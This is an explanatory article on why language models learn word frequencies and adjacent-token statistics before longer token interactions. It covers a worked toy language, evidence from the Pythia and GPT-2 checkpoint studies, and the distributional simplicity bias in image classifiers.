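# Why language models learn low-order token interactions before higher-order ones

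## What does it mean to learn low-order token interactions first?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it makes these predictions on an enormous body of text and its weights change slightly after each batch. The predictions improve in a recognisable order. At first they reflect how common each word is overall, then which word tends to follow which, and only later longer combinations. In *Position*, a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that this order holds across model sizes and architectures.

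Researchers have offered several competing explanations for why language models learn low-order token interactions first. They disagree partly because they use "low-order" to mean at least three different things. It helps to separate these meanings before asking why models learn any of them first.

### How a language model trains

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator".

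The training loss measures how bad the model's predicted probabilities are. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The expected loss is lowest when the model gives each token exactly the probability with which it occurs in that context.

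Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, write one step as new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. They compute the gradient over the whole dataset each time, which makes the mathematics tractable. Real pretraining estimates it from one batch of text at a time.

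Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted average of their transformed vectors. A residual connection adds the layer's output to its input, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the original token's vector and the layers' outputs. This matters for the learning order because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the current token always has a direct path to the output that passes through no layer, and that path can affect only the statistics of which token follows which. A transformer without attention layers has only this path, so the best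 it can do is predict the next token from the current one.

### N-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. In the sentence "I have a dog whose name is Lucy" (Tsvetkov, 2022), "dog" is a unigram, "a dog" is a bigram and "have a dog" is a trigram. An n-gram model predicts a token from the n−1 tokens before it. A unigram model therefore ignores context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, a bigram model uses only the previous token, and a trigram model uses the previous two.

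An n-gram model estimates the probability of a next token by counting how often that token followed earlier occurrences of the same n−1 tokens, then dividing by the number of those occurrences. The counts can come from the whole training corpus or only from the text the model is currently reading. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies the second case. Each sequence comes from its own randomly drawn n-gram language, so frequencies from the rest of the training data are of little use and the model has to pick up the statistics as it reads. This is a form of in-context learning, in which predictions improve along a sequence because the model uses that sequence's regularities. The literature uses "bigram" for both cases, but a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

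### Context length, distance and interaction order

Interaction order is the number of tokens, including the predicted one, whose joint values matter in a way that no smaller subset of them captures. It differs from an n-gram model's context length, which is the number of preceding tokens the model can use. It also differs from how far apart the relevant tokens are in the text.

Interaction order is different from context length, as skip-grams show. A skip-gram is a combination of tokens with a gap in it, such as "the _ dog", where any word may fill the blank. The word "the" makes "dog" more likely two places later. A bigram model can't use this pattern because its context is too short, but the pattern involves just two tokens, so its interaction order is two, the same as for "the dog". An interaction can also be both high-order and long-distance. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers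 with a single attention layer learn what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the present token B together change the probability of C. An example is "keep … in mind", since "in" alone is a poor clue to "mind".

| Pattern | Preceding tokens needed | Largest distance | Interaction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the dog" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "the _ dog" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
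| "keep it in mind" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A trigram probability is therefore a mixture. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits it up using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two tokens occur together than they would if they were independent. For a token c after a and b:

log P(c | a, b) = log P(c) + PMI(c; b) + PMI(c; a | b)

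The paper then fits simple regressions to recover each quantity from a language model's internal vectors. The unigram part is the easiest to recover. The PMI terms are much harder to recover than the full conditional probabilities, and the gap is widest for trigrams. So a model can look as though it has learned trigrams when much of the match to trigram probabilities comes from word frequency. Even the last term in the formula isn't purely third-order, because a plain skip-gram link between a and c also makes it nonzero.

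Theorists usually describe this in terms of moments. A moment of order k is the average of a product of k input coordinates. Text can be given coordinates by replacing each token with a one-hot vector, a block of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) give an example with a two-word vocabulary, "apple" and "pear", in which "apple apple pear" becomes (1,0 | 1,0 | 0,1). The product of the second and fifth coordinates is 1 if the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple", and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that combination. Belrose and colleagues prove that every moment of one-hot text is the frequency of some set of tokens at some set of positions.

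Their theorem uses a broader definition of n-gram statistics than usual. It includes skip-grams, so the theorem is about interaction order, whether or not the tokens are consecutive. Their experiments on language models cover only runs of consecutive tokens, because including skip-grams would have taken too much memory and storage.

### A toy language

A language small enough to work out by hand makes the differences concrete. It has two tokens, +1 and −1, and every text is three tokens long. The tokens x1 and x2 are independent coin flips. The third depends on them:

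P(x3 = +1) = (1 + 0.4 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x1·x2) / 2

A unigram model of the third token averages over the first two tokens. Since x2 and x1·x2 are each +1 half the time and −1 half the time, their terms cancel, leaving 1.4/2 = 0.70. A bigram model conditions on x2, so only the x1·x2 term cancels. It predicts 1.7/2 = 0.85 when x2 is +1 and 1.1/2 = 0.55 when x2 is −1. A trigram model can use the full rule.

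A model that assigns the correct probability p to one of two possible outcomes has an average loss of h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits. The unigram loss is h(0.70). The bigram loss is the average of h(0.85) = 0.610 and h(0.55) = 0.993, and the trigram loss is the average of four such values.

| Prediction for x3 | Uses | Probability of +1 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | nothing | 0.50 | 1.000 |
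| Unigram | overall frequency | 0.70 | 0.881 |
| Bigram | x2 | 0.85 if x2 = +1; 0.55 if x2 = −1 | 0.801 |
| Trigram (full rule) | x1 and x2 | 0.95 for (+1, +1); 0.75 for (−1, +1); 0.45 for (+1, −1); 0.65 for (−1, −1), with x1 first | 0.756 |

The loss can't go below 0.756 bits because x3 is partly random even when the rule is known. The loss falls in successive steps of 0.119, 0.080 and 0.045 bits.

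Because the tokens are ±1, the coefficients in the rule are moments. The average of x3 is 0.4, the average of x2·x3 is 0.3 and the average of x1·x2·x3 is 0.2. The average of x1·x3 is zero, and x3 is +1 with probability 0.70 whichever value x1 takes, so x1 alone does not help predict x3. It helps only in combination with x2, so the last term is a genuine third-order interaction.

Replacing 0.2·x1·x2 with 0.2·x1 makes x1 act on x3 directly, as a skip-gram. The four trigram probabilities become 0.95, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, which are the old numbers with the last two swapped. The unigram, bigram and trigram losses stay the same, but the language no longer has any third-order moment beyond what the pairs and single frequencies account for. A training curve that passes through 0.881, 0.801 and 0.756 is therefore compatible with either language, so it can't by itself show that a network has moved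 from second-order to third-order interactions. A predictor that uses only x1 would distinguish the two languages, because it predicts 0.80 or 0.60 in the altered language, depending on x1, and always 0.70 in the original.

There is one more complication, and it affects how far experiments are comparable. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, define interactions in the exponent: the probability of a text is proportional to e raised to a sum of terms, each involving two tokens ("two-body"), three tokens ("three-body") or more. Interactions then add up on a logarithmic scale. Rewritten that way, the original toy rule is

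ln [P(x3 = +1) / P(x3 = −1)] = 1.12 + 0.91·x2 + 0.26·x1 + 0.67·x1·x2

and a pair term for x1 has appeared, although x1 and x3 are uncorrelated. The altered language likewise gains a small x1·x2 term, of 0.26, so it is second-order on the probability scale and third-order on the logarithmic one. The original language is third-order on both, which makes it the safer example.

### Why the order needs explaining

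The formula for cross-entropy loss does not require a model to learn pairs before triples, and the full rule gives the lowest loss from the first training step to the last. Starting from a uniform guess, a model of the toy language would cut its loss from 1.000 to 0.971 bits by learning only the triple term, or to 0.934 bits by learning only the pair term.

The loss can also fall without the model passing through the n-gram predictions. Suppose a model strengthened all three terms in proportion, from zero to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss would fall the whole way. At the halfway point, half of the triple term would be in place and the loss would be 0.835 bits, lower than the unigram model's. The model would never have made the bigram prediction. Gradient descent could in principle take this route. Real networks take a different one because of how their weights change or because of the statistics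 of text, and this needs an explanation.

The shrinking gains are probably part of the reason models learn low-order interactions first, but they don't fully explain it. A smaller gain can explain why a model learns an interaction more slowly, but not why it starts learning it later. The gains in the toy language also shrink because the coefficients 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 were chosen arbitrarily, whereas natural text contains many strong three-token patterns and many weak pairs.

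Learning low orders "first" can mean that the orders overlap or that they are learned in separate stages. A network whose coefficients are 0.40, 0.28 and 0.08 partway through training has nearly finished learning pairs and is already learning triples. A network whose coefficients stay at 0.40, 0.30 and 0 for a long time has learned in separate stages. Both networks learn low orders first, but an explanation that predicts separate stages makes a much stronger claim, which is easier to refute.

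Belrose and colleagues argue that networks use low-order statistics of their training data before higher-order ones, which they call a distributional simplicity bias. They motivate this claim with a series expansion of the loss in which high-order moments contribute little at the start. Im and colleagues analyse the first gradients of a transformer whose weights begin near zero, and find that bigram statistics enter the weights at a lower power of the learning rate than wider context does. Rende and colleagues attribute the order mainly to the layers. In their simplified attention networks, the last layer changes first and can fit only pairs by itself, and higher orders appear as earlier layers start to contribute. Varre and colleagues show that, in their in-context task, the weight settings that produce shorter n-gram predictions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes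 and training slows. The amount of data may also matter, since Cagnetta and Wyart found, in work on artificial grammars cited by Rende and colleagues, that transformers learn correlations over longer distances as the training set grows. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may just favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that in natural data these happen to be patterns that low-order statistics describe well.

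## Which statistics do real language models pick up first?

Much of the evidence on n-grams in real pretraining runs comes from Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights, from the whole of training, so researchers can study how the models changed. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. They move from unigram to bigram predictions in the first 1,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the run.

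### Scoring models on artificial text

One way to find out whether a model relies on low-order statistics is to test it on text that has no others. Belrose and colleagues counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the Pile, built a unigram and a bigram model from the counts, and sampled artificial text from each ("unigram text" and "bigram text"). They then measured the loss of the Pythia checkpoints on sequences of 2,049 such tokens. (Experiments on "clones", artificial copies of a dataset that keep interactions up to a chosen order, use a similar idea.)

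The loss on generated text has a known floor. If q is the probability that the generator gives to a token and p is the model's probability for it, then at each position

expected loss = H + Σ q·log₂(q/p)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is the entropy, the loss of a perfect predictor. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Belrose and colleagues give H as 2.89 bits per byte of text for the unigram generator and 2.04 for the bigram one. Whatever a model loses beyond 2.04 on bigram text therefore comes from the difference between its predictions and the bigram model's.

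At every model size, the loss on both kinds of text fell steeply from the start of training, reached its lowest point between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. The loss on unigram text reached its lowest point first. Both losses fell again later, apparently through in-context learning.

The rise in loss also indicates what the model has learned. A model that has learned how often "the" follows "of" will assign "the" a high probability after every "of". In unigram text, "the" is no more likely after "of" than anywhere else, so these predictions increase the loss. Similarly, a rising loss on bigram text suggests that the model has started to predict from longer patterns, which bigram text doesn't contain. By step 256, after roughly half a billion tokens, the Pythia models were already moving away from bigram predictions.

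The 12-billion-weight model's low loss on bigram text early in training must come from statistics stored in its weights. If the model were instead learning the pair frequencies in context, its loss would fall from the beginning of a sequence to the end, and Belrose and colleagues found no such fall early in training. The random seed, which sets the initial weights, made very little difference to the curves, and a longer warmup (the opening period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value) did not consistently change their shape.

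The loss on text from trigram and 4-gram models never rose, although the trigram curve flattened at around the time the unigram and bigram curves were rising. The experiment therefore shows when unigram-like and bigram-like prediction peaked, but not whether or when trigram-like prediction did.

### Following predictions on ordinary text

Artificial text differs from the real sentences that models train on, so other researchers compared models with n-gram predictions on ordinary text. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed five pretraining runs of a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights, each from a different random seed, and tested them on 1 million tokens of unseen English. The models generated short, repetitive phrases early in training, and longer, more coherent text only later. A bigram predictor that always picked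 the most likely next token would also repeat itself, because once a token recurred, the same continuation would follow.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) summarizes the experiment as showing that the model's probabilities correlated best with unigram probabilities at first, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to at least n = 5. Chang and colleagues describe the process as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the rarer n-grams. The periods in which a model learns each order must therefore overlap, since it can have learned the common trigrams while it is still learning rare bigrams.

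A much smaller model went through a similar sequence. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an attention-only transformer with two layers and about 3 million weights on part of the Pile. The cross-entropy between its predictions and the bigram frequencies in the data was lowest near step 900, at 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) above the entropy of the bigram distribution. This gap is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the model came close to bigram prediction without quite reaching it.

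Between steps 900 and 6,500, the same model got much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences. It also began to depend on its positional embedding, the vectors that encode each token's position. When Hoogland and colleagues set those vectors to zero, the loss began to diverge from the intact model's only in this second period. This makes sense because predicting trigrams, unlike bigrams, requires knowing which token came just before the current one. But their score for longer n-grams used a fixed set of frequent sequences, so it shows when the model learned common phrases and reveals little about trigrams in general.

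Michaelov and colleagues ran the widest comparison, covering 1,418 checkpoints. They used the Pythia models and an existing set of GPT-2 models trained on the web corpus OpenWebText. They also trained 18 models of their own, six each of a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The new models had 130 to 169 million weights and trained on the same OpenWebText sequences in the same order, so architecture was the main difference between them.

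Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on about 78,000 words in natural sentences from another web corpus, FineWeb. Each word was fifth or later in its sentence, and none of the sentences appeared in the training data. They computed each word's log-probability under a checkpoint and under n-gram models with n from 1 to 5, using counts from the checkpoint's training corpus. They then correlated the checkpoint's log-probabilities with those of each n-gram model across all the words.

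In every set of models, the correlation with shorter n-gram predictions peaked before the correlation with longer ones. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Small models ended up about as close to the 5-gram predictions as large models did, but they stayed closer than large models to the unigram and bigram predictions.

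The three architectures behaved very similarly. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. An explanation that depends on attention layers can therefore account for the early part of the order only if something in Mamba and RWKV plays the same role. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause. That is plausible, but all the models were also trained by gradient descent on English text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the training method or the language. It also provides little evidence about later training, because the Mamba and RWKV runs stopped after about 2 billion tokens.

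The timing varied more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally moved through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models moved through it later. The number of tokens a model had been trained on didn't predict the timing any better than the number of steps. Models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps covered about 0.5 million tokens and each of Pythia's about 2 million. If the amount of text alone determined the timing, they would have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia. The runs also differed in other ways, so the amount of text may still affect the timing, but these results count against it being the only factor.

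### Why the dates differ

In Pythia, loss on bigram text is lowest by step 256. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026), a study of how long people look at each word, finds that the same models' correlations with bigram and trigram probabilities on real text both peak around step 1,000. The two results use different measures, loss in the first case and correlation in the second.

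| Study | Models | Measure | Closest match to n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion weights | Loss on unigram and bigram text | Steps 64 to 256, unigram first |
| Michaelov and Levy | Pythia | Correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities of real words | Around step 1,000 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, 3 million weights | Cross-entropy against bigram frequencies | Around step 900 |

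Part of the difference comes from the text used for each measurement. After step 256, a Pythia model probably keeps learning bigram statistics while it also starts to use longer context. Using longer context raises the loss on bigram text, where that context is noise. In real text, a word that fits the previous two words usually fits the previous one as well, so using longer context can preserve the correlation with bigram probabilities or even raise it for a while.

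The scores also differ in that loss depends on the exact probabilities, while correlation depends only on whether they rise and fall together. Suppose a model gave every word that occurred half its bigram probability. Its log-probabilities would all be 1 bit lower than the bigram model's, so its loss would be 1 bit higher, but the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities would still be 1. A model can therefore move away from bigram predictions on one score while moving closer on the other.

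The earlier date marks when Pythia's predictions are closest to a bigram model's on text that has only bigram structure, and the later date marks when its ranking of real words is closest to a bigram model's. Neither is the moment when Pythia "learned bigrams". Pythia's checkpoints are also sparse in this period, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so bigram and trigram correlations that seem to peak together may peak several hundred steps apart.

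The near match between step 900 in the small transformer and step 1,000 in Pythia means little, because the runs used different architectures, sizes and settings. Michaelov and colleagues also found that step counts don't carry over even between models of similar size.

### Separating pairs from word frequency

A more basic problem is that word frequency confounds all the correlations. A bigram log-probability is the unigram log-probability plus the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, so the predictions of a model that has learned only word frequencies will still correlate with bigram probabilities.

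In text from the three-token toy language, the unigram model's log-probabilities for the actual third tokens correlate at 0.73 with the bigram model's and at 0.65 with the trigram model's. So as a network learns the overall frequency of the third token, its correlations with all three models rise together. A rising bigram correlation is therefore weak evidence of bigram learning, and the order in which the correlations peak is more informative than their size.

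The 5-gram scores of Michaelov and colleagues also overlap with shorter n-gram scores. Many five-word sequences never occur in a training corpus, so the researchers used Stupid Backoff, a method that falls back on a shorter context, at a discount, when it can't find the longer one. For many of the test words, the "5-gram" probability was probably a discounted trigram or bigram probability.

To reduce the overlap, they fitted a regression at each checkpoint that predicted the model's log-probability for a word from three quantities: its unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Each coefficient shows what one quantity adds beyond the other two. At first the unigram coefficient rose sharply, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose, after which both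 changed slowly. When the unigram coefficient peaked, the regression accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. There is therefore a period when word frequency accounts for most of a model's behaviour and longer n-grams add nothing.

However, the regression can't show that models learn pairs before triples. It has no bigram or trigram term, so a model that had learned only pairs would still get a positive 5-gram coefficient.

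The similarity coefficient may be more informative. Michaelov and colleagues calculated similarity from word embeddings, vectors that place words with related meanings close together. They compared each word's vector with the average vector of everything before it in the sentence. This is close to adding up separate comparisons with each earlier word, so the measure mostly reflects pairs of words, at any distance. The coefficient rose in the first period, along with the unigram coefficient and before the 5-gram one, as we would expect if interaction order mattered more than context length. This is only weak evidence, since the embeddings came from other models and one version of the measure correlated at nearly 0.7 with word frequency.

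*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* addresses the overlap by treating PMI as a separate quantity. The study fitted its regressions, known as linear probes, to Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights at 19 checkpoints. The n-gram statistics came from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The researchers tested each probe on n-grams that were not in its training data, so memorising particular n-grams couldn't improve its results. The table gives the R² of the best layer's probe at the end of pretraining, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounted for.

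| Quantity to recover | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Bigram PMI alone | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram PMI alone | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The models may have learned many three-token patterns despite the low score for trigram PMI. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can express, and the models might store these patterns in some other form. The targets are also noisy, which limits how well any probe can do. The study included three-token sequences that occur as few as two times in WikiText-103, and a PMI estimate from two occurrences is unreliable.

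Bigram PMI also depends partly on word frequency. It is the bigram log-probability minus the unigram log-probability, so among pairs that do occur, those with a rare second token tend to have high values. A probe that detected only the second token's rarity could therefore score above zero, which may explain some of the 0.64.

The study also found that the divergence between the models' predictions and the unigram distribution on real text was lowest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, and then grew. Long afterwards, the probes could still recover unigram log-probabilities well, so the models still encoded how common each word is. The correlations fell because the models were adding information from context, which moved their predictions away from plain frequency.

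As for timing, the study looked at the gradient of the loss with respect to the models' internal vectors, which shows which changes to those vectors would affect the loss most. For each n-gram statistic, it compared how much of the gradient lay along the direction that the probe had found and how much lay along the direction of a control probe with randomly assigned targets:

Concept Energy = log₂(share along the real probe's direction / share along the control probe's direction)

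A value of 1 means the real direction gets twice the share. If a statistic is unrelated to the gradient, the value should be positive about half the time. Over the first 32 training steps of Pythia-1B, it was positive in 75 percent of the measurements for bigram PMI and 22 percent for trigram PMI. In the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 71 and 33 percent. From step 64 onwards, the value for trigram PMI was also positive more than half the time in both models.

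This is the most direct sign in the Pythia models that the pair term affects training before the three-token term does. It doesn't show that word frequency comes before pairs, because unigram log-probability was positive in only 64 and 56 percent of the early measurements, a smaller share than for bigram PMI. But most of the early values were close to zero, and a measure based on a single direction is noisy, so these percentages are much weaker evidence about unigrams than the regressions and the artificial text.

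## What does the distributional simplicity bias claim, and does it explain the order?

The most general account of the learning order comes from image classification. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that a neural network classifier first learns to tell classes apart by their means, then by their covariances, which measure how pairs of input coordinates vary together, and only later by their higher-order statistics. They called this the distributional simplicity bias and proposed that it holds for any classifier trained with stochastic gradient descent.

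The conjecture is about which statistics of the data affect the network, whereas other simplicity biases concern the function the network computes. Spectral bias, for example, is the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other. A network can show the distributional bias while its function stays equally simple throughout, as in the smallest example.

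### The order in a single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues analysed a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input coordinate x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results, scales the sum to give λ, and passes λ through an S-shaped function σ. They trained it to separate two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The points of each class filled a rectangle in a plane, and the remaining input coordinates were noise. A straight line can separate the two rectangles perfectly.

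With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to

E[(y − σ(λ))·σ′(λ)·x_i]

where E is the average over the data and σ′ is the slope of σ. Refinetti and colleagues expand this expression in powers of λ. Since λ is a weighted sum of the inputs, a term containing λ^k averages products of k + 1 input coordinates. Each further power of λ therefore brings in moments one order higher.

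When the inputs average zero overall, the only term without a power of λ is E[y·x_i]. It equals half the difference between the two class means along coordinate i, so the weights grow in the direction of m, the vector from one class mean to the other.

The first power of λ brings in second moments. The weights now settle where w is proportional to W⁻¹m, where W is the within-class covariance matrix. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two uncorrelated coordinates, with within-class variances of 4 and 1. The means alone give weights in the ratio 1 to 1, while Fisher's discriminant gives 0.25 to 1. If the classes are Gaussian, this raises accuracy from 67 to 71 percent.

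The next power adds nothing for the rectangles, because the two classes are symmetric and have the same covariance. The third power brings in fourth moments. Refinetti and colleagues remove the part that the means and covariances already determine, which leaves the fourth cumulant within the classes. This cumulant is zero for Gaussian data. They treat it as small and obtain a correction that turns the boundary towards the perfect line. Using the raw fourth moment instead turns the boundary in roughly the opposite direction.

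In simulation, the perceptron first lined up its weights with m, then moved them towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally reached zero test error. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so only the statistics that determined its direction changed.

The simulation is stronger evidence than the derivation here. The expansion is most accurate when λ is small, but λ is typically about 1 at the simulation's starting weights. The derivation also shows where the weights would settle without the higher powers, but not how long they stay there when all the powers act at once.

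### Training on synthetic copies

The perceptron calculation doesn't carry over even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues studied larger networks experimentally. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and made artificial copies that preserved different amounts of its statistics. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on each copy and on the real photographs, starting from the same weights each time. They then tested every network on the same set of real photographs.

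| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian per class | Class means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network for each class | Class means and covariances, some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | A closer approximation to the photographs | About 2,000 |

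So for the first 50 steps, the network benefited from nothing in the photographs beyond their means and covariances. A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer also matched the more faithful copies for longer.

The experiment separates second-order statistics from higher-order ones, but it doesn't show that networks use third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. No probability distribution has nonzero cumulants up to a chosen order above two and only zero cumulants beyond it. The two more realistic copies therefore differ from the photographs at many orders.

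Their curves also stayed together for longer than they would if the networks learned the orders strictly in sequence. The two copies probably have different third-order cumulants, so networks trained on them should diverge soon after these cumulants begin to matter. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant affects the network at that stage.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, deeper networks trained on the Gaussian copy diverged very early in training from those trained on real photographs. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward broadly accept the conjecture, but in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) they call the results from the copies "somewhat preliminary", which seems fair for anything beyond the second order.

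### Expanding the loss in moments

Belrose and colleagues offered a more general argument for the bias. They take a network with fixed weights, write its loss on an input x as L(x), and expand L around the average input μ. Averaging over the data gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2!)·Σ L_ij·E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j)] + (1/3!)·Σ L_ijk·E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)] + …

Here L_ij and L_ijk are the second and third derivatives of the loss at μ, and the sums run over all choices of coordinates. The averages are central moments, or moments measured from the mean. The first-order term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero, so the mean enters only through μ. The expansion requires a smooth loss whose series converges. Networks of ReLU units don't strictly qualify because ReLU has a sharp corner, although smooth functions can approximate it as closely as one likes.

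Belrose and colleagues argue that the low-order terms dominate at the start of training. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by another coordinate can't increase an average, so E[x_i·x_j] is at most E[x_i]. For independent coordinates, the moments shrink exponentially with order, which roughly offsets the exponential growth in their number. The factor 1/k! then makes the total contribution of order k fall very fast as k grows, provided the derivatives of the loss are "reasonably well-behaved".

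During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments they multiply, which can make the higher-order terms larger. Belrose and colleagues suppose that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third, and so on. They add that low-order terms account for more of the initial loss, so gradient descent plausibly reduces those terms until little improvement is left in them.

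They present all this as intuition, and it has gaps, one of which concerns the factorial. The third-order sum counts every triple of different coordinates six times, once for each ordering, which cancels the 1/3!. Similarly, the second-order sum counts every pair twice, which cancels the 1/2!. A particular three-token pattern therefore carries no factorial penalty relative to a particular pair. The factorial limits only the total for each order, and even that total can rise at first. If the sum before dividing by the factorial were 100 at second order and grew tenfold with each order, the contributions would be 50 at second order and 167 at third, and would not begin to fall until after the tenth.

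The argument about shrinking moments has a different problem, because the inequality holds for ordinary moments while the expansion contains central ones. For example, if two coordinates are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a third is 1 exactly when they differ, then every pair has zero covariance but the joint third central moment is −1/8. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help either. Halving every coordinate divides third moments by eight, but the same network expressed in the new units has third derivatives eight times as large.

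The conclusion therefore depends on how the derivatives behave, which the argument doesn't derive from the way networks train. For example, if a language model starts by assigning every token exactly the same probability, its loss is the same for every text, so every term after L(μ) is zero and the expansion doesn't rank the orders. Which order the model learns first then depends on how fast each derivative grows as the weights change. The expansion contains no learning rate and no equation for the weights, so it can't predict when Pythia's loss on bigram text would reach its minimum.

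### Grafting and deleting statistics

Belrose and colleagues also proposed two criteria for whether a network "uses" only low-order statistics, and these don't depend on the expansion. Giving inputs from class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network classify them as B ("grafting"). Removing the information in the higher-order statistics should leave its performance intact ("deleting").

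They trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones, reversing the earlier experiment. This is more direct evidence about ordinary training because the networks learned from ordinary data.

To graft means and covariances, they used a formula from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The formula stretches and shifts the images of one class until their mean and covariance match those of another. After 1,024 training steps on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had received. Random guessing would give 10 percent, and a network unaffected by the edit would score much lower because it would keep choosing the original class. A cruder edit, which changed the distribution of each pixel separately and mostly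 preserved the correlations, had its greatest effect at step 512.

To delete higher-order statistics, they sampled images from the maximum-entropy distribution with a class's low-order statistics, so the images were otherwise as random as possible. If only the mean and covariance are fixed, that distribution is a Gaussian. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with independently sampled pixels than on images that also had the right covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training even classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones.

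The ability usually faded later, as expected if networks come to rely on higher-order structure. It faded least on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where means and covariances alone produce recognisable digits. For photographs of house numbers, however, no network did better than chance on the independent-pixel versions. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the great variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds. A network can learn low-order statistics first only if they contain something useful.

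Belrose and colleagues ran only the deletion test on language models, by scoring Pythia on unigram and bigram text. They did not graft the statistics of one kind of text onto another, so the evidence from text addresses only one of their two criteria.

### Why n-gram statistics are moments

To apply this to text, Belrose and colleagues rely on their theorem that the moments of one-hot encoded text are n-gram statistics, including skip-grams.

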